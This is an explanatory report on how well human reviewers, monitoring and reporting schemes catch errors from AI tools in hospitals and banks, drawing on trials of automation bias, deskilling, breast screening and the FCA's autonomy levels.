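Beede, Baylor and colleagues studied Google's AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, 2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes, often in rooms they could not darken enough, and the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. The clinics had to refer these patients elsewhere, even when a nurse could see that the eye looked healthy. An accuracy figure based only on gradable images would not reflect these rejections and referrals.

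*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes how an English hospital trust introduced AI that detects fractures, studied the cases in which clinicians and the AI disagreed, and turned the recurring problems into a checklist for later projects. The trust has since used the checklist for other tools, including AI that reads chest scans. The checklist's developers do not count this as independent validation, because the same trust wrote the checklist and tried it out.

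A short trial can easily miss rare errors. A ward that discharges ten patients a day will produce 200 discharge summaries in 20 days. If the tool makes a dangerous mistake in one summary out of 500, there is a 67% chance that none of those 200 will contain one (0.998²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67). Staff on a trial ward also know that managers are watching, and the tool is new to them, so they probably read the drafts more closely than they will a year later.

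### What a clinician's signature can catch

Once an AI tool is in general use, the clinician's signature is often the only check on an individual output before it reaches the patient. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve outputs, but the assumption behind this approach is "fragile". Clinicians already work at the limits of their time and attention, and now have to oversee the software as well as care for the patient.

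The ward doctor soon runs out of time to check forty summaries, because comparing each one properly with the notes takes ten minutes, or six hours and forty minutes in total. A doctor with that much time could catch errors that no earlier test was designed to find, such as a summary that is accurate but leaves out something the patient confided that morning. But like the loan officer, the doctor sees too few outputs to notice a mistake that the tool repeats across the hospital.

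Notes drafted by an ambient scribe, a system that listens to a consultation and writes the clinical note, are harder to check than discharge summaries. A ward doctor can compare a summary with six days of records, but a family doctor reviewing a scribe's draft may have only memory to check it against. If the patient mentioned at the door that her chest sometimes hurts on the stairs, and the draft omits it, the doctor has to remember this after seeing several more patients. A recording or transcript would help, but keeping one creates a privacy risk, and reviewing it uses up much of the time the scribe saved.

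NHS England published *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (2025) in April 2025, and the part for technology leaders reached its third version in July 2026. The original guidance advises organisations to assign a Clinical Safety Officer, identify key risks, complete the DCB0160 documents and assess the effects on data protection, according to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025). NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* advises staff to check that their organisation has approved a product before using it.

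A scribe is a medical device if it is intended to support diagnosis, treatment or automated clinical actions, according to NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*. NHS England required suppliers applying to join its registry of scribes to have class 1 device status and evidence of benefit in the NHS. Class 1 is the lowest risk class, and most class 1 devices need only the manufacturer's own declaration that they meet the rules, with no check by an outside body. The rules may change, since the *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) from the MHRA, Britain's regulator of medicines and medical devices, published recommendations for a future framework in September.

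*Beyond Time Saved* suggests a way for doctors to test an AI scribe. For about one consultation in 20, the doctor writes or dictates a brief note before looking at the AI's version, then compares the two. The order matters because a doctor who reads the draft first may not notice what it leaves out. The article also recommends closer checks of complicated or sensitive conversations, such as telling a patient about a serious diagnosis.

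One doctor's sample is too small to prove much. A family doctor with 25 consultations a day would compare about 25 notes in 20 working days. Even if none of those notes had errors, the true error rate could be as high as 11%. If 40 doctors pooled their results and found no errors in 1,000 comparisons, the upper limit would fall to 0.3%. To pool results, the practices would need somewhere to record the comparisons and someone to read them.

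### Monitoring after launch

A hospital's AI tools, like a bank's models, can get worse after launch. IHI, an American healthcare quality organisation, recommends monitoring how well a model performs statistically, whether patients benefit, and whether clinicians use it as intended. Hospitals need to measure these separately, because an accurate alert doesn't help patients if nurses have learned to dismiss it.

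An AI system's average accuracy can hide a serious failure. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* notes that a system may stay accurate overall while getting worse in one hospital, on one generation of equipment or for one group of patients. Suppose a tool is right for 95% of patients, and its accuracy then drops to 60% for the one patient in 20 who has kidney disease. Its overall accuracy falls only to about 93%, a drop that a committee might attribute to chance.

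If a model warns that a patient will deteriorate and the team treats her in time, she stays well and the warning looks like a false alarm. The model therefore appears less accurate when staff respond well to its alerts, so reviewers have to read some of the cases to tell useful warnings from mistaken ones.

Someone also has to be responsible for acting on the results. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, uses the term "accountability vacuum" for cases in which no one has clearly taken responsibility for designing, buying, testing, monitoring and correcting a clinical AI system. Her examples include Epic's sepsis model and the Thai eye clinics. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* proposes that each tool have a named clinical owner, a version record that the hospital keeps independently of the vendor, and criteria set in advance for when to recalibrate or restrict it.

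It is hard to know how many hospitals check AI outputs before they reach patients. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the system after launch. The reviewers responded with a six-point checklist that runs from initial design to maintenance.

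Yesil's review cannot establish its conclusion that human oversight "vanishes" when the software goes live. A study may omit a hospital's safety committee because its subject was the model's accuracy, or because the researchers finished writing before routine monitoring began. Even if the 12 studies were a random sample, finding none with an oversight mechanism would be compatible with up to 22% of all such studies reporting one. If only half of the projects with a mechanism mention it, up to 44% could have one. Most American hospitals also reported in ASTP's survey that they evaluate their predictive models, which gives some reason to doubt Yesil's conclusion.

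Doctors may have monitored these systems, but the studies don't report how they did it, how long it took or what they found. Much of the research also stops too early to show how monitoring works in practice. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* covers 50 other studies, of which 76% used past data and only 12 involved prospective or real-time use. A hospital that wants to copy a proven monitoring system therefore has few published examples to choose from.

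### Reporting errors beyond the hospital

If twenty hospitals use the same product and each sees a particular error once, each may treat it as a doctor's slip. Someone has to collect the reports to discover the pattern. American hospitals must tell the FDA and the manufacturer when a medical device may have contributed to a patient's death, and must tell the manufacturer about serious injuries. That duty does not cover software that doesn't meet the definition of a medical device, so the FDA might never learn of a fatal error in a discharge summary written by such software.

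In August 2026 ECRI, an American nonprofit that investigates patient safety, expanded its Problem Reporting Network to cover AI. The network has taken confidential reports about medical technology since 1972. Clinicians and hospitals can now use it to report a suspected AI error, including one caught before it reached a patient. ECRI's clinical and engineering experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a hazard, they alert manufacturers, care providers and regulators.

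ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Ambient scribes were the AI tools respondents encountered most often. In the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, reported an error that had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is too small to give a national rate, but it is worrying that so many in a group like this could not say whether they had seen an AI error.

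Voluntary reports can reveal a fault and sometimes its cause, but not how common it is, because ECRI does not know how many times hospitals used the tool or how many errors went unreported. A product with fifty reports may be less reliable than one with five, or its users may be more numerous and more conscientious about reporting errors.

Reporting also depends on someone suspecting the AI. If the man with pneumonia bleeds again, his family doctor may be the first to connect the bleeding with the prescription she renewed. She will see a mistake in a summary that a ward doctor signed, and has no reason to report a drafting tool she has never heard of. The hospital would be more likely to hear about the mistake if it labelled AI-drafted summaries and gave family doctors a contact for errors.

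## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

A hospital that relies on a doctor to sign off on an AI system's output, or a bank that relies on an underwriter to approve it, assumes that the reviewer will notice most of the system's mistakes. Researchers can test this by deliberately giving people wrong advice and counting how often they reject it. Most of these experiments involve doctors, and very few involve loan officers.

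### Automation bias, justified trust and loss of skill

Automation bias means following a machine's advice despite evidence against it. Without such evidence, relying on a machine is often sensible. If a scoring model is right 98% of the time and an underwriter has no reason to doubt a particular score, the underwriter is justified in trusting it, even if it turns out to be wrong. The underwriter who approved the refusal of the woman's car loan showed automation bias only if something in the file should have raised a doubt, such as a debt at an address where she had never lived.

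Deskilling is a decline in people's ability to work without AI. After two years of using an AI model, an underwriter might fail to spot a mixed-up credit file when the model is down. Automation bias is different because a trainee can show it in the first week, before they have built up any skill.

Researchers have to measure automation bias and loss of skill separately. For automation bias, they compare how people perform on the same cases with wrong AI advice and with no advice. For loss of skill, they take the AI away and compare people's performance with how they did before they had it. Neither test shows whether people do better with the AI overall, which depends on how often the AI is right.

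Doctors also rely too much on advice from other people. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount with either label. Part of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a general difficulty in judging advice.

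### Doctors with a failing machine

In November 2026, *npj Digital Medicine* published a randomised study, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. According to Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, 48 physicians in the study classified heart sounds with help from an AI system while the researchers cut its reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Six physicians (12.5%) mentioned a decline in the system's reliability without being prompted. When the researchers asked about it directly, the share who reported one rose to 37.5%.

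In the last stage the system was always wrong, so physicians could be right only by disagreeing with it. Their accuracy of 58% therefore means that they rejected 58% of its answers, although most of them did not report that it had deteriorated. This matters for a hospital that expects its doctors to report a failing system, because a doctor may correct many individual errors and still not realise that someone should switch the system off.

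Neely notes that this was a laboratory task on one skill, that 38% of the participants were still in training, and that few real systems fail so abruptly. The researchers also deliberately mismatched the sounds and images in the last stage, and they call their results initial evidence. Still, the difficulty is probably not limited to heart sounds, since *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI system's suggestions.

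An earlier experiment with 27 radiologists shows how experience can help reviewers catch AI errors. According to Sánchez, Dratsch and colleagues asked the radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale and showed them ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten of these ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
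|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists answered incorrectly most of the time, either by accepting the suggestion or by making some other mistake. But the AI's error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than radiologists would meet in practice, and the participants knew that no patient depended on their answers.

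AI can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez reports a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI missed, the typical reader found 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many difficult cases. For a ward doctor, the equivalent would be an AI-drafted discharge summary that leaves out an allergy.

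Some hospitals hope training will solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

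Physicians with flawed ChatGPT advice scored an average of 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with unaltered advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT. Errors were inserted into the advice for three of the six cases. If they didn't affect scores on the other three, they lowered scores on the flawed cases by about 28 points.

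The course did not fully protect these physicians. It may have helped them somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians would do better to ignore ChatGPT.

### Errors in AI-drafted notes

A doctor who reviews a draft has to find mistakes before correcting them. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes an October 2026 trial in a children's emergency department. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to receive discharge documents based on either a standard template or a language model's draft. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts.

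Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing. They removed 18 of the 22 statements the model had added without support (82%), but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly (27%). An invented symptom probably conflicts with what the doctor remembers about the child, whereas a wrongly expanded abbreviation still reads like normal medical language.

The missed errors seem to have done little harm. Yesil reports that none of the 117 final records for physicians contained a discrepancy rated seriously consequential, and that families understood the two kinds of document equally well. But a trial of this size at one hospital could easily miss a rare dangerous error. The blood thinner in the pneumonia patient's summary is more like a bad abbreviation than an invented symptom, because he did take the drug until his doctors stopped it.

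A hospital can't judge its reviewers by how much they edit. NYU Langone, a New York health system, tried an AI summary tool on 100 general medicine admissions. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that residents (doctors in training) edited a smaller share of the AI summaries than of the physician-written ones. Senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. A manager who saw only the editing figures might have concluded that the AI drafts were better.

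Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a study in which most primary care physicians missed significant errors in AI-drafted replies to patients.

*For the record*, a literature review on AI note-taking, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in their sentences, and these are easy to notice. The paper warns that omissions may be particularly hard to find.

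Reviewers can also make a good draft worse. JUCM, an urgent care journal, describes a South Korean study in which six emergency physicians produced discharge notes for 50 patient cases. AI drafts that a physician had edited scored higher than handwritten notes for completeness, correctness, conciseness and usefulness. But the unedited AI drafts scored slightly higher for completeness than the edited ones, at 4.34 out of 5 against 4.23. Some of the cuts may have improved the notes in other ways.

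### What doctors can do when the AI is off

The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez cites, doctors found an adenoma in 54.8% of patients with AI's help, compared with 40.4% without it.

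Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres started using it for other examinations. The detection rate fell from 28.4% in the 795 unaided examinations from the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4% in the 648 from the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, two of the researchers told GI & Hepatology News in an article on The Hospitalist's website.

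This was a comparison over time, not a randomised trial, so something else may explain the decline. For example, if doctors tended to switch on the AI for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, the patients examined without it would have had fewer of them. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some differences, but three months is too short to show whether it lasts. An editorial called *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes contrasting results from a different group as a reassuring signal.

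Even if the decline is real, patients may be better off as long as the AI is working. The decline matters when the AI fails or when the doctor is supposed to check it. A doctor who finds fewer adenomas unaided will probably catch fewer of those the AI misses.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence in favour of people and AI working together comes from MASAI, a breast screening trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, an AI system marked suspicious areas on each mammogram and gave it a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it.

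Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, according to Sánchez. They also had 44% less reading to do. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm, so the higher detection rate alone would not prove that the screening was safer. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round is due.

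Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the totals as 82 and 93. The ratio of the rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the 12% fall could be due to chance. The researchers had decided beforehand to count screening with AI as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, which they narrowly did.

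Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups. Sánchez points out that none of the published analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

Other screening trials also had good results, but they tested different arrangements. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* cites a Korean study in which a single radiologist with AI support found 13.8% more cancers. In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist with an AI system did no worse than two radiologists, and neither did the AI alone. The review gives a combined figure for the three trials but advises against using it, because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

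### Why the results differ

MASAI's results are compatible with the experiments on automation bias. Those experiments measured what happens when the AI is wrong, while MASAI measured results across all the women in the trial, most of whom the AI probably scored sensibly. Radiologists could have become worse at finding the cancers the AI missed and still have found more cancers overall.

Suppose 1,000 women have breast cancer and radiologists working alone would find 738 of the cancers. The AI marks 850, and radiologists confirm 88% of those, or 748. Of the 150 cancers the AI misses, they find 39%, or about 59, compared with 71%, or about 107, without the AI. Automation bias makes them miss 48 cancers, but their total still rises from 738 to 807. The 850 and the 88% are invented, and the other rates come from different studies, so the example shows only that the findings of automation bias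 and better overall detection are compatible. Skitka's students showed the same pattern with their automated aid.

The form of the AI's output probably also affects how well reviewers catch errors. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at that spot, but a doctor checking a proposed diagnosis has to do much of the reasoning that the AI was meant to save. Sánchez suggests this as one explanation for why AI helps in screening but did not clearly help in a trial of written cases. The 50 physicians in that trial typically scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have written poor prompts or rejected good advice, but nobody tested what caused the gap.

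The Swedish trial also tested a complete procedure. Its designers decided which images needed a second reader and followed the women for two years, so they learned of most of the cancers everyone had missed. By contrast, a ward doctor who signs discharge summaries rarely learns which of them were wrong.

The effect of the error rate on the comparison is less clear. In the experiments, between 30% and 100% of the advice was wrong at the worst points, far more than a hospital would tolerate. With a more reliable system, people might do better because they have fewer errors to catch, or they might stop checking the advice.

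### The thin evidence from banks

Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bankers have begun to worry that bored employees will miss the mistakes of AI models that are usually right. But there is little controlled evidence on how loan officers or fraud analysts review AI outputs.

In the largest experiment, the European Commission research that the EDPS cites, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that 1,411 banking and human resources professionals followed a discriminatory AI system as readily as a fair one. A bank should therefore not expect its officers to filter out a biased model's recommendations. The fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it, according to EU Policy Lab (2025). The experiment did not test whether officers would notice a stranger's debt in a credit file.

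Bank staff don't always defer to a model. *Managers versus Machines (2022)* cites work by Carter and Hersh with a large bank, in which most managers kept their existing beliefs after seeing an algorithm's insights into how loans would perform. This finding is no more reassuring than automation bias, because managers who resist a bad model to their customers' benefit may also resist a good one that would have helped them.

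*How can I choose an explainer? (2021)* describes an experiment on whether explanations of a model's score help working fraud analysts decide on payments to an online retailer. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods (2022)* describes a more realistic follow-up with the same analysts. The model scored each payment from 0 to 1,000. The retailer's system automatically approved payments scoring below 500 (82.1% of the total) and rejected those above 617 (3.2%). Most of the cases the analysts reviewed scored between those two thresholds.

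Both experiments used payments from this band, where the model was uncertain and the analyst had to decide. They therefore provide little evidence about whether an analyst would catch a mistake the model made with high confidence. If a payment made with a stolen card scores 120, no analyst will see it unless a separate rule flags it.

None of these studies measured what share of false reasons or wrong refusals loan officers catch. A bank that wants to rely on such a figure will have to measure it on its own cases.

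### What review does to 10,000 outputs

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs and 200 of them (2%) are wrong. If a reviewer catches and corrects 60% of the errors, close to the rate at which physicians rejected the failed heart-sound system, 80 errors remain.

The reviewer also makes mistakes with the 9,800 good outputs. If the reviewer wrongly overrides only 1% of them, that adds 98 new errors. The total is now 178, which is 22 fewer than before the bank paid someone to read all 10,000 outputs.

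In general, let N be the number of outputs, e the share that are wrong, c the share of errors the reviewer catches, and f the share of good outputs the reviewer wrongly changes. The number of errors after review is:

N × [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f]

Review reduces the number of errors only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f, where e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of errors the reviewer corrects, and f is the share of correct outputs the reviewer makes wrong. With c at 60% and f at 1%, the AI's error rate must be above about 1.6%. If the provider improves the system until its error rate is 1%, the same reviewer will correct 60 of the 100 errors in 10,000 outputs but introduce 99 new ones, leaving 139.

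A bank may still have reason to keep its reviewers once a model is good enough, because the formula counts every error equally and some errors are much worse than others. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrong override, review reduces the harm from 2,000 units (the original 200 errors) to 898 (80 missed errors and 98 wrong overrides).

The bank could also lower f without making reviewers less critical by having someone else decide on each proposed override before it takes effect. The reviewer in this example wants to change 218 outputs and is right about 120 of them. Checking those 218 again would take much less work than checking all 10,000.

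### When a second reviewer helps

A bank might have two people review everything. If each catches 60% of the errors and their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a given error is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so about 32 of 200 errors would get past both. But if they always miss the same errors, 80 would get past both, as many as would get past one reviewer alone.

Most pairs of reviewers are somewhere between independent and identical. If each reviewer has a probability c of catching an error, and ρ is the correlation between their successes (0 for independent reviewers, 1 for identical ones), the chance that both miss an error is (1 − c)² + ρc(1 − c). When c is 0.6 and ρ is 0.5, both reviewers miss 28% of errors, or 56 out of 200.

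Two reviewers' misses can be correlated even if the reviewers never speak to each other, because some errors are harder to catch than others. At the catch rates from the children's emergency department, one doctor checking 100 unsupported additions and 100 wrong abbreviations would miss about 91 of the 200. If all the errors were equally hard to catch, a second doctor working independently would reduce this to about 41. Because wrong abbreviations are harder to catch, about 56 errors would remain, nearly all of them abbreviations.

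The result also depends on who can change an output:

| Arrangement | Errors missed | Good outputs wrongly changed | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| One reviewer | 80 | 98 | 178 |
| Two identical reviewers | 80 | 98 | 178 |
| Two independent reviewers, either can change an output | 32 | 195 | 227 |
| Two independent reviewers, both must agree to a change | 128 | 1 | 129 |

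When either of two reviewers can change the AI's output, few of its errors get through, but wrong overrides double. Requiring both to agree almost eliminates wrong overrides but leaves more of the AI's errors uncorrected. Where a missed error could kill someone, a hospital might reasonably let either reviewer make changes, accepting more errors in total in return for fewer missed ones.

The bank could do better than either rule by sending disagreements to a third person. The two independent reviewers would disagree on 290 of the 10,000 outputs. If the third person settled all of those correctly, about 33 errors would remain: 32 that both reviewers missed and one good output that both wanted to change.

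*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI in ScreenTrustCAD acted as a third reader. The two radiologists could not see its results, so their judgements stayed independent of it. If the AI's score was above a set level, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it.

In the bank's four-eyes check, the second approver sees that an underwriter has already agreed to the refusal. The two judgements would be more independent if the bank hid that approval or gave the second approver different evidence, such as another credit agency's file. Otherwise, both approvers may wrongly attribute a stranger's debt to the applicant for the same reason.

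### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Requiring reviewers to record their own view before they see the AI's answer may reduce its influence on them. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes supporting research, in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI system when they saw its recommendation before forming a judgement.

In the heart-sound study, however, Neely reports that physicians who formed a view before seeing the AI's answer were 52% accurate in the final stage, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The study included only 48 physicians, so some of that gap may be chance, but the result does not support having reviewers form a view first.

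One possible explanation is that a doctor who is unsure of a heart sound records a tentative opinion, then drops it when the machine's result differs. Recording an opinion first can help only if the doctor's judgement is good enough and the doctor keeps to it after seeing the machine's result. A hospital could ask a colleague to settle these conflicts instead of the same doctor, though neither study tested that.

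Another option is for the AI to check the clinician's work. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a system in African primary care that comments on what the clinician has already written. Clinicians changed nothing in response in 62% of consultations, made minor changes in 24% and made major changes in 13%. In one case, the AI pointed out a child's bowel symptoms that the clinician's original assessment had left out, and the clinician then examined and treated the child for them. Clinicians can still accept a bad suggestion, but they have to do their own assessment first. The approach does not suit discharge summaries if the aim is to spare the doctor from writing them.

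### Showing when the AI may be wrong

A reviewer who knows which outputs are doubtful can spend more time on them. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of this idea with 72 physicians trained in AI. They assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green rating for each recommendation. Each rating averaged scores from three language models of different families.

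The physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best evidence for any of the remedies here, although the true benefit could be small. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the lights together, so it cannot show which helped.

The lights depend on the other models detecting the error. If three models all relied on the same outdated drug chart, they might show a green light for the blood thinner, and the ward doctor would then have even less reason to check it. Using models from different families reduces this risk but can't correct an error in the information they all receive.

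*Unequal Uncertainty (2025)* examines what could happen when a lender has its officers pay extra attention to a model's uncertain predictions. An officer might overrule an unfair refusal because he or she knows something the model does not. But the officer might also refuse an applicant whom the model would have accepted, and if such refusals fall more often on a protected group, that group ends up worse off than with the model alone. A bank that flags uncertain scores should therefore compare how often officers overturn refusals and acceptances in different groups of applicants.

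Explanations are a less promising form of warning. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7% in an experiment when they used a systematically biased model. Accuracy was 63.9% when the model's predictions came with explanations, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

### Limiting the workload

The case for workload limits is based more on arithmetic than on trials. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At that rate, forty discharge summaries would take three hours, and a doctor with one hour would have to skip or skim most of them.

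AI may not save enough time to make room for checking its output. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* describes a small randomised trial at Kyoto University Hospital, in which 17 eye doctors completed discharge summaries and referrals for six simulated patients. Those who edited AI drafts finished each summary about 59 seconds faster on average than those who wrote from scratch. The confidence interval ran from 151 seconds faster to 32 seconds slower, so the drafts may have saved no time. A hospital should measure the saving, rather than assume it, before giving doctors more summaries to sign.

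More time makes careful review possible, but reviewers also need a way to recognise errors. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes for each case, and flawed advice still lowered their scores.

### Planting known errors

Neely recommends that organisations plant known errors in the AI's outputs and measure how many their reviewers catch. This is an opinion about good practice, and he cites no trial in which it improved reviewers' accuracy. The test is still useful because without it a bank has to guess the values of c and f.

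Suppose the bank plants 50 false reasons in draft refusal letters over a month and its underwriters catch 30. The estimated catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could be from about 45% to 74%. The bank also needs to know how often underwriters wrongly change correct letters. If they do so in 5 of 500 letters that an expert has already confirmed, the estimate is 1%, with a range of about 0.3% to 2.3%. If 2% of the AI's letters contain errors and underwriters catch 60% of them, review adds more errors than it removes once underwriters wrongly change more than about 1.2% of correct letters. That threshold falls within the range, so even this fairly large test could not settle whether the underwriters were reducing the number of wrong letters.

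The planted errors have to resemble real ones. Underwriters who catch every absurd letter may still approve one that gives a plausible but false reason. Similarly, the emergency doctors removed invented statements but missed bad abbreviations. The bank should report the catch rate for each kind of error, and its software must prevent planted letters from being sent to customers.

A hospital has to be more careful, because a false entry in a live patient's summary could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. It can use copies of old cases instead, although doctors who know they are being tested will probably read more closely than usual. If they still catch only a quarter of the wrongly continued medicines, the hospital would do better to have software compare the first and last drug charts than to remind doctors to be vigilant.

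## Oversight when AI acts without approval of each decision

Having people "in the loop" to approve every output is slow and expensive, and they still miss many errors. A bank or hospital may therefore prefer delegation, in which a person "on the loop" sets limits in advance and the AI system acts within them without further approval.

Banks have let software act by itself for decades. Nobody approves each card payment, because software applies a rule that a manager chose. An AI agent has more freedom, because the manager who launches it sets the goal and the limits but leaves the agent to choose the steps. Suppose the bank that refused the car loan uses an agent to handle complaints about fees. The agent reads the customer's message, chooses which records to open, works out whether the fee was fair and pays a refund if it was not.

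*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) distinguishes autonomy from automation. Adding AI to an already automatic loan assessment barely changes what people do, because nobody was deciding those cases one by one.

### Five levels of autonomy

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an outgoing executive director, to study how AI could change consumer finance by 2030. He received 140 written submissions, and the work also included a survey of more than 5,000 consumers, according to the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, published on 6 July 2026. The review's main tool is a scale of five levels, which Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* traces to an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

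Each level is named after what the person does. The examples below are from the review and all concern financial crime, which banks must look for and report to the authorities.

| Level | The person's part | Example at a bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Uses AI as a tool | An analyst asks the AI to explain an unusual transaction |
| 2. Collaborator | Works alongside the AI | An investigator and the AI build a money-laundering case file together |
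| 3. Consultant | Decides after the AI recommends | The AI sorts alerts and proposes which ones to escalate |
| 4. Approver | Authorises what the AI has prepared | The AI investigates and drafts a report to the authorities, and an analyst approves sending it |
| 5. Observer | Monitors the results | The AI pursues investigations and adapts its methods, while people watch for a decline in its performance |

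A bank could easily place itself at the wrong level. A loan officer who receives a recommendation to refuse is formally at level 3, but if the officer has a minute for each case and the refusal letter is already written, the job is closer to level 4.

Mills does not expect every use of AI to reach level 5, and thinks full autonomy is unlikely to suit the current rules or British public opinion. However, one in five British adults is already open to AI making financial decisions for them.

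He concludes that the existing framework remains sound but will come under strain. No firm he heard from wanted to change the Senior Managers Regime's approach to accountability. He judges that the regime works well up to level 3 and that oversight becomes harder at level 4. By level 5, the responsible manager is still easy to name but may be unable to show that anyone had meaningful control over what the AI did.

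The Consumer Duty becomes hard to apply at about the same point, because a customer who agreed once to let an agent manage her savings may not understand the thousands of small decisions that follow. Problems for the operational resilience rules begin much earlier, because even firms that use AI only as a tool may all depend on the same few providers.

Managers already lack clear guidance on reasonable steps, so Mills recommends that the FCA track the move to higher levels of AI autonomy and clarify how its rules apply at those levels. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the FCA's board and executives decide which of his recommendations to adopt.

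### The case against approving every decision

In May 2026, executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, questioned the use of a human in the loop to govern AI. They suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026).

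One argument for their position is volume. If a bank handles two million payments a day and a person needs one minute to approve each, the bank needs nearly 4,800 people working seven-hour days. Another is speed. Mills expects criminals to use AI agents that carry out whole cyberattacks at machine speed, and a defence that waits for an employee's approval would come too late.

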